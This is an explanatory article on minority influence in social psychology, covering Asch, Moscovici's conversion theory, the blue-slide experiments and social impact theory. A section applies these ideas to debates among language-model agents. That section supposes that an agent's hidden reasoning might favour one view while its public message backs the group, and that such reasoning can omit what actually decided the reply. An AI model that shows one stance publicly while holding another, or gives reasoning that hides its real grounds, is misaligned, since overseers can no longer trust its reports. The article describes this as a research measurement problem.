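# Minority influence theory and groups of AI agents

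## How social influence is defined and measured

Minority influence occurs when a few members of a group move members of the majority towards their position. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici made it a subject of research in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that a few people who keep to their position can change what the others privately think, even while the others still disagree in public. In *Minority Influence*, Prislin (2022) counted 271 empirical studies published between 1960 and 2020. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether minority influence also occurs among language models that hold discussions with one another. To study it in either people or models, researchers must separate what a member says in front of the group from what that member would answer alone. Psychologists first met this problem when studying the opposite case, in which a majority pressures one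 person.

### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Most later work starts from experiments that the American psychologist Solomon Asch ran around 1950. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, put a male college student in a classroom with about eight others who were working with the experimenter. Everyone said aloud in turn which of three lines matched a standard line in length, and the student answered next to last. The correct answer was obvious, but on 12 of the 18 trials the others all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

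Asch tested 123 students in this way. On the 12 misleading trials, 36.8% of their answers were wrong, compared with less than 1% among 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else's answers. About a quarter of the 123 students made no errors, and about another quarter were wrong on eight or more trials. Asch thought it was a mistake to treat submission as the model for all social influence, since most of the answers had stayed correct.

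One of Asch's variations bears on the difference between public and private opinion. He arranged for 14 students to arrive "late", so that they heard the majority answer aloud but wrote down their own answers. Errors fell to 12.5%, so a good part of the original effect depended on having to answer aloud. But these were different students from the ones who had answered aloud, so the comparison doesn't show whether any particular student in the main experiment believed the wrong answer he gave. The written answers also weren't fully private, since 13 of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

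### Why people give way, and what changes when they do

A hypothetical case helps explain the terms. A university asks a class of twenty students about its written final exam. Eighteen want to keep it, and two argue for an oral exam instead. In a show of hands at the end of the meeting, one of the two votes for the written exam after all.

The student might have done so for either of two reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence leads people to conform to what others expect, because meeting the expectation brings approval and failing to meet it brings coldness. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality. The influence is normative if the student votes with the class to avoid irritating eighteen classmates, and informational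 if the student reasons that eighteen classmates have probably noticed some drawback of oral exams. The two usually occur together.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence using Asch's line task, with 101 students in New York and 24 misleading trials across two runs. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47. The prize gave students no information about the lines, but it did give them a reason to feel an obligation to the group, and about half the students in that condition mentioned such a feeling unprompted. The errors made behind partitions without a prize are harder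 to interpret. Some may reflect informational influence, but questionnaires showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous.

The BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives the usual rule of thumb that informational influence normally changes people's opinions, while normative influence often brings only outward agreement. The rule is fair, but it combines why a person gives way with what has changed afterwards. Compliance refers only to what has changed. It means public agreement without private change, as when a student raises a hand for the written exam but still prefers the oral one.

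Moscovici complained that a science built on such cases cannot explain how opinions change. If influence ran only from the many to the few, each group would settle on whatever most of its members already think and stay there. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports his objection that research between the 1940s and the 1960s took the prevailing norm as given and studied how people adapt to it. Prislin makes the point with historical examples, arguing that political systems, scientific paradigms and fashions do get replaced and that a few people start the change.

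The designs of earlier experiments had helped to hide the fact that majorities and minorities influence each other. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) pointed out that conformity studies used confederates as the majority and an unsuspecting person as the minority, so they could not detect minority influence. They also criticized studies in Moscovici's tradition, which planted confederates in the minority and so could not detect majority influence. Each tradition had a theory suited to the one direction of influence that its experiments allowed.

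Moscovici borrowed the religious term "conversion" for the change he thought minorities bring about, which is private change towards a source's position with little or no public agreement. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, describe a person who gives up a usual response and adopts another "without necessarily being aware of the change". In the class, a convert would be one of the eighteen who votes openly for the written paper but then prefers the oral exam in a private ballot. Moscovici explained conversion by proposing that a persistent minority makes people examine the issue itself, whereas a majority only makes them compare answers.

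Minority influence is the broader term, and conversion is one form of it. The student might also come to support the oral exam and say so at once, which is ordinary persuasion. Prislin notes that in groups that must reach a joint decision, members often move towards the minority publicly and on the issue under discussion, whereas studies of people reading a message alone mostly find that views change privately and on related issues.

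### What makes a minority

So far "minority" has meant few people. Seyranian, Atuel and Crano (2008), in *Dimensions of Majority and Minority Groups*, found three definitions in the research literature: small numbers, low power or status, and a position that runs against the norm. A group can fit one definition and not another. The British in colonial India were few but powerful, while Black South Africans under apartheid were many but oppressed. The two students are a minority in number. They are also a minority in position if the department has always used written exams, and in status if they joined the class last week. If they were the class's elected representatives, they would be a minority in number but not in power or status.

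In Asch's experiment, the confederates were the majority in the room, but they held the deviant position by the standard of the norm, since nearly everyone outside the room would have rejected their answers. An experiment that manipulates only the number of people on each side may therefore not show which kind of minority produced the result. Seyranian and colleagues report that most experiments do manipulate number. When they asked 77 students to describe minorities and majorities in their own words, the answers fell into eight themes, including power, social category and ill treatment. Holding an unusual opinion was not one of the themes, although the influence experiments are about opinion.

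### Detecting a change that people do not show

A show of hands misses people who have changed their minds but keep quiet about it. Researchers therefore distinguish manifest influence, which is change in the responses a person gives openly on the point the source addressed, from latent influence, which shows only in private, later, or on a related question. In *The social psychology of minority influence*, Mugny and Pérez (1991) think that the classic studies overlooked minorities partly because they did not make this kind of distinction. Researchers use three contrasts to separate manifest from latent influence.

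Researchers can compare public and private answers using the show of hands and an unsigned ballot. Anyone who openly sides with the two students becomes a deviant too, and the ballot removes that risk. Support for the students that appears only on the ballot therefore suggests that people held back in public to avoid becoming deviants. If the majority has less support on the ballot than in the show of hands, some of its public support was compliance.

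Influence can also be measured either immediately or after a delay. The university could repeat the ballot a month later. By then, people would have had time to think, and the two students and the awkwardness of agreeing with them would have faded from mind. Researchers seldom do this, and Prislin observes that most studies measure the response to influence once, or at best twice.

Direct measures of influence use questions about the exact point the source argued, such as whether the exam should be oral. Indirect measures use questions about a related point the source never mentioned, such as whether seminar presentations should count towards the final mark. Someone who has taken in the minority's underlying idea, that speaking tests understanding better than writing does, can answer an indirect question more readily than someone who has only picked up the slogan. Butera and colleagues list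 further indirect signs of influence, including more original answers, more elaborate reasoning and greater resistance to later attempts at persuasion.

All of these measures need a comparison class that never heard the two students, since some people may have liked oral exams or seminar presentations all along. The measures are also often hard to separate in practice. A ballot after the meeting is both more private and later than a show of hands during it, so a difference between the two could come from the privacy or the delay. If a theory allows an effect to appear in private, later, or on a related question, an experimenter has several chances to find one by luck, unless the theory specifies beforehand which measure should change.

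Asking people for a private opinion can change how they respond later. When Deutsch and Gerard had students write their judgment on an unsigned sheet before hearing the others, errors in the face-to-face condition fell from 7.08 to 1.67, although the students knew that nobody would collect the sheets. A ballot before the class meets might likewise make the eighteen less likely to change their position. Private answers may also shift without any change in perception. Moscovici and Personnaz raised this doubt about Moscovici's earlier experiments on naming colours, in which people who had heard an unusual word many times might have kept using it in the next test with no change in what they saw. The doubt is at least as serious for language models, because their replies depend heavily on the wording of the text they are given.

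### Groups of language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues a text. It computes each next piece of text from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A language-model agent is a language model that takes turns in a conversation or task, with its own instructions and memory.

A researcher who runs the exam debate with agents writes twenty sets of instructions. Two of them tell the model to argue for the oral exam no matter what the others reply. The agents given these instructions are called planted agents, and they correspond to Asch's confederates. The other eighteen are ordinary agents, which receive the question but no instruction to favour the oral exam. Ordinary agents may not prefer the written paper, so the researcher has to check that the planted agents are opposing a majority.

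A simple controlling program then runs the meeting. On each turn, it sends the model one agent's instructions and the transcript so far, then adds the reply to the transcript. Every agent reads the shared transcript, but none reads another's instructions. All twenty agents can be the same model with the same weights, in which case they differ only in their instructions, their place in the order and the randomness in how the model picks words. An agent's public stance is what it says about the disputed claim in the shared conversation.

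"Private" can mean at least three things for such an agent. The simplest is an answer given in a separate call. The controlling program copies the agent's instructions and the transcript, adds a question such as "Which exam do you prefer?", records the reply and keeps it out of the shared conversation. This reply resembles the ballot, but a student in a polling booth can see that nobody is watching, while the agent has to rely on the wording of the question. If the question does not mention that the others will never read the reply, there may be nothing else in the text to mark it as private.

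Many models also write out reasoning before they reply, and the program can hide that text from the other agents. An agent might write "the oral exam sounds better, but the group wants the written paper" in its hidden reasoning and then back the written paper in its message, which would look much like compliance. But the reasoning is also text the model generated, and it can leave out whatever determined the reply.

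The remaining sense concerns the model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. A researcher with access to these numbers can train a probe, a small statistical classifier, on labelled examples to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. If the probe's output for "oral exams give fairer marks" shifts during the debate, the model's representations have changed, even if its messages don't show it. The change may not affect the model's answer, because a probe can pick up information that the model represents but does not use in choosing its answer.

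Whichever of these a researcher measures, the conversation does not alter the model's weights, although a developer may later train the model on transcripts as a separate procedure. While the debate lasts, it affects an agent only through the text that the program supplies at each turn. A student can remember the argument after leaving the room, but a model that is not given the transcript answers the exam question with the same probabilities for each reply as before the debate.

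This makes the contrast between immediate and delayed answers hard to apply to AI agents. A researcher can put a long stretch of unrelated work between the debate and the question, with the transcript still in the text, or can start a new conversation and supply a stored memory, usually notes that the agent wrote earlier. In the second case, the result depends on the notes. An agent could summarise the same meeting as "two members favoured an oral exam" or as "oral exams are fairer", and only the second summary presents the minority's position as a conclusion.

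## The conversion account: consistent minorities change private judgment

Moscovici's conversion theory, published in 1980, predicts that a minority will have little manifest influence but more latent influence, and that a majority will have the opposite effect. He derived both predictions from an idea about what people attend to when others disagree with them.

### From open dissent to private change

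Moscovici assumed that every attempt at influence creates a conflict, whether a majority or a minority makes it. In the class debating its exam, the eighteen students who favour the written paper can end the conflict by pressuring the other two. The two can't do the same, because they lack numbers and most of the class assumes they are wrong. They can only prolong the conflict, by holding to their case and rejecting compromises such as an oral exam for volunteers.

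In Moscovici and Personnaz's version of the theory, this refusal shows the others that the two students have a clear view and are committed to it. It also gives the class something to explain. The easiest explanations are about the students themselves. Perhaps they write slowly or want to make trouble for the department. The conflict is strongest when no such explanation is readily available, which is why Moscovici usually planted two confederates in his experiments. People can dismiss a lone dissenter as eccentric or confused about the task. When two seemingly independent people give the same odd answer, observers have to attribute it at least partly to the object. A minority therefore needs both diachronic consistency (holding one position over time) and synchronic consistency (agreement among its members).

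If the two students persist, their classmates begin what Moscovici called validation: they check the claim against the object or the arguments. At first most of them think the proposal is wrong, but some later consider that it may have merit and start thinking about exams instead of the two students. One may remember a friend who knew the subject well but wrote badly under time pressure. Moscovici and Personnaz expected this check to be thorough, because siding with a minority is difficult and people want good reasons first. Mugny and Pérez suggest that even people who set out to refute a minority have to study its arguments closely, and may absorb some of them along the way.

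A student persuaded by the arguments may still keep quiet to avoid becoming a deviant too. Moscovici and Personnaz also mention reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be limiting one's freedom of choice. In either explanation, the minority's presence discourages agreement, and the change appears once people judge alone.

Santin and Wolter (2023), in *A Inovação pelo Conflito de Ideias*, highlight a stronger prediction, that the less people change their public answers, the more they should change their private ones, because they need to resolve the conflict one way or the other. So the students who never speak up for the oral exam should be the most likely to come to favor it privately.

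The theory explains majorities differently. Suppose that a student who prefers the written exam discovers that eighteen of the twenty want an oral one. Their view seems normal and legitimate, so the student wonders why they disagree and does not think again about exams. This is social comparison, in which people attend to how their answer differs from other people's and not to the object itself. Moscovici and Personnaz had seen something similar in earlier experiments. Participants who heard others call a blue slide green tried to work out why they saw it differently, and concentrated on what everyone was saying instead of the slide. Their public answers had little to do with what they saw, so their private judgments did not change.

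Moscovici meant the theory to apply to active minorities, which Santin and Wolter define as groups that have their own norm and want others to adopt it. A sect that lives by its own rules but recruits nobody would not count. Santin and Wolter also report Moscovici's view that the minority must come from outside the majority's group, because a group pressures its own dissenters and ignores the content of what they say. This condition is hard to reconcile with his experiments, in which the confederates passed as fellow participants.

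The theory also doesn't explain how a private change becomes a public one, as Moscovici and Personnaz acknowledged. Social psychologists had long studied how people come to believe in what they already do publicly, but minority influence raises the reverse question of how people come to act publicly on what they already believe. Mugny and Pérez describe a sequence in which people reject a new idea, repeat and discuss it during a period of incubation, and finally convert, but they don't explain how this happens. The gap matters for a theory of social change because students who changed their minds only in private would still vote for the written exam.

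### The blue slides

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux ran the founding experiment in 1969. The participants were female students, in groups of four naive participants and two confederates. Everyone first passed a colour vision test, so participants could not blame a strange answer on poor colour vision. Each group then looked at 36 blue slides that differed only in brightness, although Santin and Wolter note that the blue had a slightly greenish tinge. Each person named the colour aloud and estimated the brightness, which the researchers asked about only to make the task seem realistic.

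In some groups the two confederates called all 36 slides green. In others they said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, in random order. A control group of 22 students judged the slides with no confederates present.

The students who faced the consistent pair answered "green" 8.42% of the time, or about 388 of 4,608 answers by Santin and Wolter's calculation. The rate was 1.25% with the inconsistent pair and 0.25% in the control group, where one student gave both of the "green" answers. The effect of the consistent pair was small, but it raised the rate well above the control group's.

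The inconsistent pair said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent pair but had only about an eighth of the effect over the control group, so the number of times participants heard the word can't explain the difference. But the pairs differed in more than consistency. The inconsistent pair called twelve blue slides blue, which confirmed what the participants saw, and they switched for no visible reason, which made their "green" answers look like mistakes. The comparison shows that switching at random removes most of a minority's influence, but not that a minority has to give the same answer every time.

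The researchers then tested for latent influence. They gave each student a second task to do alone, presenting it as a separate study of how training affects vision. The task used 16 coloured disks from the Farnsworth test, a standard set of graded hues. Three were clearly green, three clearly blue, and ten in between. Each student saw every disk ten times and wrote "blue" or "green" each time. From these answers the researchers calculated thresholds, such as the point in the series at which a student was equally likely to write either word.

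Students who had sat with the consistent pair kept writing "green" for disks that the control group already called blue. The inconsistent pair produced no such shift. Santin and Wolter put the shift at 6.4% to 7.8% of the ambiguous range, depending on the threshold, which is less than one disk. They give more weight to how much the students disagreed with one another in the same test. The control group was unanimous, or nearly so, about seven of the sixteen disks, whereas students who had sat with the consistent pair disagreed to some extent about all of them, including those that are plainly blue or green.

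The stronger prediction also held. Students who had never said "green" in front of the group were more likely than the others to call the disks green afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that people had merely picked up an unusual word, because a verbal habit should have been strongest in those who had both heard the word and used it, and they shifted less. But nobody assigned students to yield or resist, so the two kinds of student may already have differed in how they saw colours or dealt with disagreement. Moscovici and Personnaz did not consider the disk test conclusive, and they designed their later afterimage experiments to replace it.

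In a questionnaire, the students rated both confederates as less competent than themselves, which fits Moscovici's claim that a minority can have influence without a reputation for being right. They rated the confederate who answered first as less competent than her partner but surer of herself. The researchers concluded that the students had blamed the first confederate for the deviant answers and had seen the second as a follower. This is awkward for the theory, because a follower's agreement is poor evidence that anything was green.

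### The same experiment with a majority

The 1969 experiment had no majority condition, so it could not show that only minorities produce a private shift. Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, added one. They kept the slides and the later colour test, and grouped either two confederates with four participants or four confederates with two participants. In each arrangement, the confederates were either consistent or inconsistent. The table shows the results of both experiments as Butera and colleagues report them.

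| Experiment | Who said "green" | "Green" answers in public | Colour threshold differs from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Consistent minority | 8.42% | Yes |
| 1969 | Inconsistent minority | 1.25% | No |
| 1969 | Nobody (control) | 0.25% | n/a |
| 1976 | Consistent minority | 10.07% | Yes |
| 1976 | Inconsistent minority | 0.75% | No |
| 1976 | Consistent majority | 40.16% | No |
| 1976 | Inconsistent majority | 12.07% | No |
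| 1976 | Nobody (control) | 1.22% | n/a |

Participants openly agreed with the consistent majority four times as often as with the consistent minority, but the majority produced no detectable change in how people later judged the disks. Moscovici called this pattern compliance. It also gives a second reason to doubt that the threshold shift was only a verbal habit. Participants in the majority condition heard "green" from four people rather than two, and said it far more often themselves. If repetition of the word had affected the colour test, they should have shown the larger shift.

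The evidence for the conclusion about majorities is weaker than the table may suggest. Moscovici and Lage compared each condition with the control group, and only the consistent-minority condition differed from it. The study could have missed a real but smaller shift after the consistent majority. To show that minorities and majorities affect private judgment differently, researchers have to compare the two directly.

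Moscovici and Lage also concluded that consistency is the main factor in the influence of both majorities and minorities, but their percentages don't quite support this. Consistency added about 9 percentage points to the minority's open influence and 28 to the majority's. Being the majority added about 11 points when the confederates were inconsistent and 30 when they were consistent. Being the majority therefore affected what people said aloud at least as much as consistency did, and even an inconsistent majority had slightly more open influence than a consistent minority. The argument that consistency is especially useful to minorities depends on the colour test.

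### What people attend to during the disagreement

In both colour experiments, the researchers inferred validation and social comparison from participants' answers rather than measuring them. In *Conflict and conversion*, Personnaz and Guillon (1985) tried to observe both processes more directly in discussions about abortion. In one condition, a single participant who supported abortion rights faced three confederates who opposed them. In the other, three such participants faced one opposing confederate. The researchers fixed the confederates' arguments in advance and recorded each discussion. They then played the recording back and asked participants what they had been thinking and feeling at the time.

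They sorted the replies into positive and negative, and into those about the content of the confederates' position and those about the relationship with the confederates. The negative replies fit the theory. As the discussion went on, participants who faced a minority thought more about the content and less about the relationship, while those who faced a majority did the reverse. Mugny and Pérez describe the difference as people attending to what a minority says and to how a majority says it.

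The result is some of the best evidence for this part of the theory, but it has weaknesses. Participants reported their thoughts afterwards, prompted by the recording, and may have reconstructed what they ought to have been thinking. The two situations differed in whether participants had allies, as well as in the size of the opposing side. Someone who argues alone against three people has good reason to worry about relationships, while someone with two allies is freer to concentrate on the argument. The study also doesn't establish that the people who thought most about the content were the ones who later changed their minds.

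An experiment by Mucchi-Faina and Pagliaro (2008), which Butera and colleagues describe, connects thinking with change more closely. University students read about a minority that wanted a comprehensive final exam, which most of them disliked. Some then listed good things that might come of meeting this minority, others listed bad things, and others listed both. Those who considered both sides moved further on related questions about making the curriculum harder, but not on the exam itself. If validation means weighing a claim for and against, it should produce roughly this result. However, the students weighed the merits of meeting the minority, not the merits of the exam, so the result fits the theory only loosely.

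Mugny and Pérez accept the distinction between comparison and validation but reject Moscovici's claim that majorities prompt comparison and minorities prompt validation. They argue that both processes can occur together, whether the source is a majority or a minority. A student may worry about looking odd and think hard about exams during the same meeting, and the worry may even prompt the thinking.

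### When people can explain the minority away

The theory requires that people have no easy way to dismiss the minority, and researchers have tested this by giving them one. In a 1984 experiment with a line task like Asch's, Gabriel Mugny of the University of Geneva first found the usual pattern, in which the majority had only manifest influence and the minority had only latent influence. He then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines which looked different were the same length. Among these participants, the majority had both kinds of influence and the minority had neither.

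Once people know that their eyes can deceive them, they can explain any disagreement about lines by assuming that one side has fallen for the illusion. Most will guess that it is the smaller side. The minority then loses its influence because people can account for its answers without looking again. The experiment supports Moscovici on minorities. It also shows that a majority can change private judgments when people have reason to treat it as a source of information, which his general statement about majorities does not allow for.

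*Una teoría psicosociológica de la influencia de las minorías*, by Stamos Papastamou and Mugny, describes an experiment in which pupils of about fifteen read a text that blamed industry for pollution and cleared individuals of responsibility. Before reading, some pupils were told that they would have to guess the authors' personality traits, and others that they would have to summarise the main ideas. The text had less influence on the pupils looking for personality traits, whether its demands were moderate or uncompromising. It had almost no direct influence on them, but still had indirect influence. The pupils who concentrated on the main ideas were more willing to accept the statements that were actually in the text, even when its demands were uncompromising.

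That pattern only partly fits the theory. The theory attributes indirect influence to people examining the claim, so if a personality explanation stops them from examining it, indirect influence should fall too. Papastamou and Mugny suggest that thinking about the minority makes people unwilling to adopt a position that is openly the minority's.

They report a similar difficulty with the fear of being deviant. In another version of the pollution experiment, they told some pupils that the study was about a tendency towards deviance and others that it was about originality. On Moscovici's account, the word "deviance" should make people hide their agreement without stopping them from changing their minds. Direct influence was lower than indirect influence under both descriptions, but it was indirect influence that fell in the deviance group. The fear of being deviant seems to discourage people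 from adopting the idea at all, not just from admitting to it.

### Patterned answers and mere repetition

In the 1969 experiment, the consistent confederates said "green" 36 times. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974) asked whether a minority has to repeat itself to be consistent. They showed bright and dim blue slides in random order and let participants name more than one colour for each. In one condition, the two confederates always said "green". In two others, they said "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones, or the reverse. Participants answered "green" more often when the confederates' answers varied with brightness than when they always said "green". They also considered the confederates who varied their answers more confident, and thought those confederates' perception was better than their own.

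The inconsistent pair of confederates in the 1969 study changed their answers at random and had almost no influence. The pairs in this experiment who changed their answers with the brightness of the slides had more influence than those who never changed. A minority can therefore vary its answers without losing influence if observers can find a rule behind the variation.

Moscovici's theory explains why. In his theory, a minority influences others because they ask why it gives its answers and conclude that it is committed to something it sees. An unbroken series of "green" answers allows this conclusion, but it could also come from someone who is stubborn or has stopped looking at the slides. Answers that follow the brightness of the slides are harder to attribute to stubbornness or inattention, because only a person who is looking can give them. The theory's variable is therefore perceived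 consistency, which the majority may infer from repetition or from other behaviour. Moscovici used "consistency" broadly, for anything from repeating a phrase to avoiding contradictions or building a logical proof.

In the 1974 study, confederates who said "green-blue" on some of the slides took a milder position than those who always said "green", and one closer to what the participants saw. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from moderation rather than from the pattern of their answers. The same ambiguity affects Mugny's experiments on rigid minorities.

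### Rigid and flexible minorities

According to the theory, a minority should gain influence by refusing to compromise, but people often dismiss an uncompromising person as dogmatic. Papastamou and Mugny (1985) recall in *Rigidity and minority influence* that a few such findings were hard to fit into the original theory of consistency. Mugny's solution was to distinguish a minority's behavioural style, which is how it opposes the dominant norm and those who uphold it, from its negotiation style, which is how it treats the people it hopes to win over. A minority can be unyielding in the first and flexible in the second. For example, an environmental group might never soften its criticism of industry, yet acknowledge that families need their cars.

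Mugny and two colleagues tested the idea in the early 1970s with visitors to a Swiss leisure centre who were generally unsympathetic to the national army. Participants, two at a time, discussed six questions about the army with a confederate who strongly supported it. The confederate always took extreme positions on the first three questions. A rigid confederate kept doing so on the last three, even though the experimenter had asked the group to reach agreement if it could. A flexible confederate gave less extreme answers on those questions for the sake of agreement, but insisted that his opinion had not changed.

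The two styles made no difference to participants' answers on the six questions, but they did affect how participants described the army on a list of forty adjectives. Those who had met the flexible confederate became more favourable to the army, and those who had met the rigid one became more hostile. Butera and colleagues call such movement away from the source a boomerang effect, and note that only a few studies have found it.

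In another experiment, about forty people who approved of conscientious objection listened to a ten-minute speech against the army. In both versions, the speaker first criticised objection as too individual a method. The flexible speaker later conceded that it could be a good method if objectors organised collectively, while the rigid speaker called it petty-bourgeois and almost reactionary. The flexible speech had more positive influence on how listeners judged anti-militarist statements. The rigid speech shifted their judgments of moderate statements in the opposite direction to the one the speaker wanted.

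Mugny (1975), in *Negotiations, image of the other and the process of minority influence*, concluded that when people see two minorities as equally consistent, the flexible one has more influence. The pollution experiments qualify this, because pupils rated the flexible and rigid texts' writers as equally consistent, but the overall influence of the two texts did not differ significantly. In the flexible text, the proposal was to fine polluting factories, and in the rigid text it was to close them. Eight of the sixteen questions that followed repeated statements from the text almost word for word, and the other eight concerned related points. The flexible text had positive influence on both sets. The rigid text influenced answers to the related questions but had no effect, or a slightly negative one, on answers to the repeated statements.

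A rigid minority, then, tends to lose its open influence but often keeps its indirect influence. The army discussions are an exception, because the rigid confederate did worse on the broader measure and no worse on the questions under discussion. Papastamou and Mugny suggest that the effect Moscovici described as typical of minorities may be mainly the effect of rigid ones. Persuasion is enough to explain how a flexible minority wins people over on the point at issue, without a theory of conversion.

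As with the patterned answers, extremity confounds the comparison. Closing a factory is more drastic than fining it, so pupils may have objected to the policy rather than the manner. Papastamou and Mugny avoided this problem in a further experiment by giving every pupil the flexible text. They first told the pupils what earlier readers had supposedly thought of its authors. Some pupils saw ten adjectives such as "stubborn", "intolerant" and "arrogant", and others saw ten such as "open", "realistic" and "cooperative". The text had less influence on pupils who expected its authors to be rigid.

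In a last variation, Mugny and Papastamou cut the pollution text in half and attributed the halves to two separate groups. A single rigid group had less influence than a single flexible one, but two rigid groups had as much as two flexible ones. Pupils still disliked the rigid groups, but their dislike no longer went together with resistance to the text, presumably because it is harder to blame a message on its source's character when two independent groups agree on it. Synchronic consistency, the reason Moscovici planted two confederates, compensated here for the groups' rigidity.

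### Consistency conveyed by wording alone

Sigall, Mucchi-Faina and Mosso (2006), in *Minority Influence is Facilitated When the Communication Employs Linguistic Abstractness*, varied perceived consistency without repetition. They relied on earlier research showing that abstract words ("I am intelligent") suggest something stable, while concrete words ("I solved the problem") suggest a single event. A speaker who uses abstract language might therefore seem to hold a more settled view.

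One hundred psychology students at an American state university read seven arguments for a compulsory comprehensive exam, all from one student. They were told that either 22% or 78% of the campus agreed with that student. The arguments had an abstract and a concrete version, with nearly the same content. For example, the abstract version said that employers preferred graduates of universities with such an exam, while the concrete version said that employers recruited more of them. Participants then rated how committed, consistent, confident and passionate the writer was, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

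When the writer belonged to the minority, abstract wording raised this rating from 8.39 to 9.45 on an 11-point scale. It also raised indirect influence, measured with questions about standards and grading, from 6.13 to 6.99. When the writer belonged to the majority, the wording didn't change either score much. Agreement with the exam itself was nearly the same in all four conditions. The researchers suspect that participants felt bound by the opinion of the exam they had given minutes earlier.

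These results fit the theory well, since the same change of wording helped a minority but not a majority. However, Sigall and colleagues could not show that perceived consistency produced the influence. The statistical evidence that it accounted for the effect of wording was weak (p = .24). Among participants who read the minority's arguments, those who thought the writer more consistent were not reliably more influenced once the researchers controlled for wording. Another possible explanation is that abstract arguments apply more readily to related questions, although the majority's abstract arguments should then have had the same advantage. The combined rating is also a broad measure of conviction, and someone can sound passionate without being consistent.

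Perceived consistency is harder to test than repetition because researchers usually ask about it after the attempt at influence. People may call a minority consistent because it persuaded them, while people who rejected it may call the same behaviour rigid. If "rigid" comes to mean any consistency that failed to persuade, no result can count against the theory. Experimenters can avoid this by changing how the source appears while keeping its position and arguments fixed, as Papastamou and Mugny did with their adjectives. An experimenter who only has a person or language model repeat a position also has to check whether the audience takes the repetition for conviction.

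## The single-process account: minorities and majorities persuade in the same way

Moscovici explained the influence of minorities and majorities with two processes, validation and social comparison. Other psychologists thought one process could explain both, and that a minority persuades people in the same way as a majority but usually less well. They gave different reasons for the minority's weaker influence. Some pointed to its small size, others to the weaker evidence that a few people's agreement provides, and others to how easily people can treat its members as outsiders.

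### Influence as a quantity

Latane and Wolf argued that the difference between minority and majority influence is "purely quantitative". They based this on social impact theory, Latane's general account of how other people's presence affects a person. In this theory, a group's impact depends on its members' strength (their status, power or ability), their immediacy (how near they are in space or time) and their number. These factors multiply one another, and each additional person adds less than the one before. Latane and Wolf express the effect of number as a power law:

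I = sN^t, where t is less than 1

Here I is the impact on one person, N is the number of people exerting influence, and s is the impact a single person would have in that situation. If the exponent t is 0.5, impact grows as the square root of N, so four people have twice the impact of one.

Latane and Davis estimated the exponent by asking 1,008 people on a university campus to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about newspapers. Some sheets already carried between one and twelve signatures, all in the same column. A single signature won over about 20% of the people who would otherwise have signed the other column. Further signatures had progressively smaller effects, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.38. In another experiment, participants rated how much they would like a stranger based on one-word descriptions from up to 24 of the stranger's acquaintances. The exponent was 0.49, and when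 the descriptions conflicted, participants seemed to subtract the smaller influence from the larger. A few dissenters therefore had the same kind of effect as many, only weaker. But these participants were forming a first impression and had no existing opinion to defend.

The theory also holds that pressure on a group is divided among its members. When two students challenge eighteen, each of the eighteen feels only part of the challenge, while each of the two feels a much larger share of the reply. The social network experiment in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* fits this idea. The minority's cohesion generally declined over time, but more slowly when people who shared the minority opinion were neighbours in the network. Having like-minded neighbours may have diluted the majority's pressure on them, or simply made them more confident.

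To include this sharing, Latane and Wolf divide the impact of the opposing faction by that of the person's own faction. If the factions are equal in strength and immediacy, and the same exponent applies to both, the formula becomes:

I = s(N opposing / N own)^t

Moscovici and Lage's 1976 colour experiment offers a test, because four confederates faced two participants in one arrangement and two faced four in the other. Under a square-root law, each participant feels √(4/2), or 1.41, units of impact from the majority and √(2/4), or 0.71, from the minority, so the majority should have twice the influence. But participants openly agreed with the consistent majority about four times as often as with the minority, 40.16% against 10.07%. Subtracting the control group's 1.22% from both figures raises the ratio to 4.4. The theory allows no exponent that gives 4.4, because it predicts a ratio of 4^t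 and requires t to be less than 1.

The theory fits the results better if impact has no visible effect until it passes a threshold. Asch found that majorities of one or two had very little effect, and Latane and Wolf suggest that people who trust their own eyes may need a certain amount of pressure before they yield at all. Suppose the threshold is 0.47 units of impact. That leaves 0.94 units for the majority and 0.24 for the minority, a ratio of about four. Suppose also that switching answers at random halves a source's strength. An inconsistent majority should then have a quarter of the effect of a consistent one, and an inconsistent minority should fall below the threshold and have no effect. Measured against the control group, the inconsistent majority had 28% of the consistent majority's effect and the inconsistent minority had none. This does not confirm the theory, because it is easy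 to fit a few results by choosing two numbers afterwards, but it does show that the open answers in the colour experiment can be explained without a special process for minorities.

The results of the private colour test are harder to explain this way. Four confederates should have shifted participants' later judgments more than two did, yet only participants who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group. Latane and Wolf acknowledged that their theory does not predict when public agreement becomes private belief. They doubted Moscovici's distinction between the two forms of influence but had no alternative explanation for the colour test.

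### Whether a minority gains by growing

Social impact theory and Moscovici's theory make different predictions about how a minority's size affects its influence. In social impact theory, each new member increases the minority's influence. Moscovici and Claude Faucheux argued that a lone dissenter could have more influence than a small group, because one person can be consistent more easily. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott suggested that a smaller minority also appears more confident, because it attracts attention and risks rejection.

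In 1977, those three researchers put six participants with one, two, three or four confederates who called blue slides "blue-green". Minorities of every size had some influence. Three confederates had significantly more influence than one or two, while four did not differ significantly from any other number. Latane and Wolf reanalysed the results and found a square-root curve fitted slightly better than a straight line. They also criticised the design because participants answered aloud, so anyone who agreed with the confederates made the minority larger for everybody else. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a minority weakens as it grows, at least up to three members.

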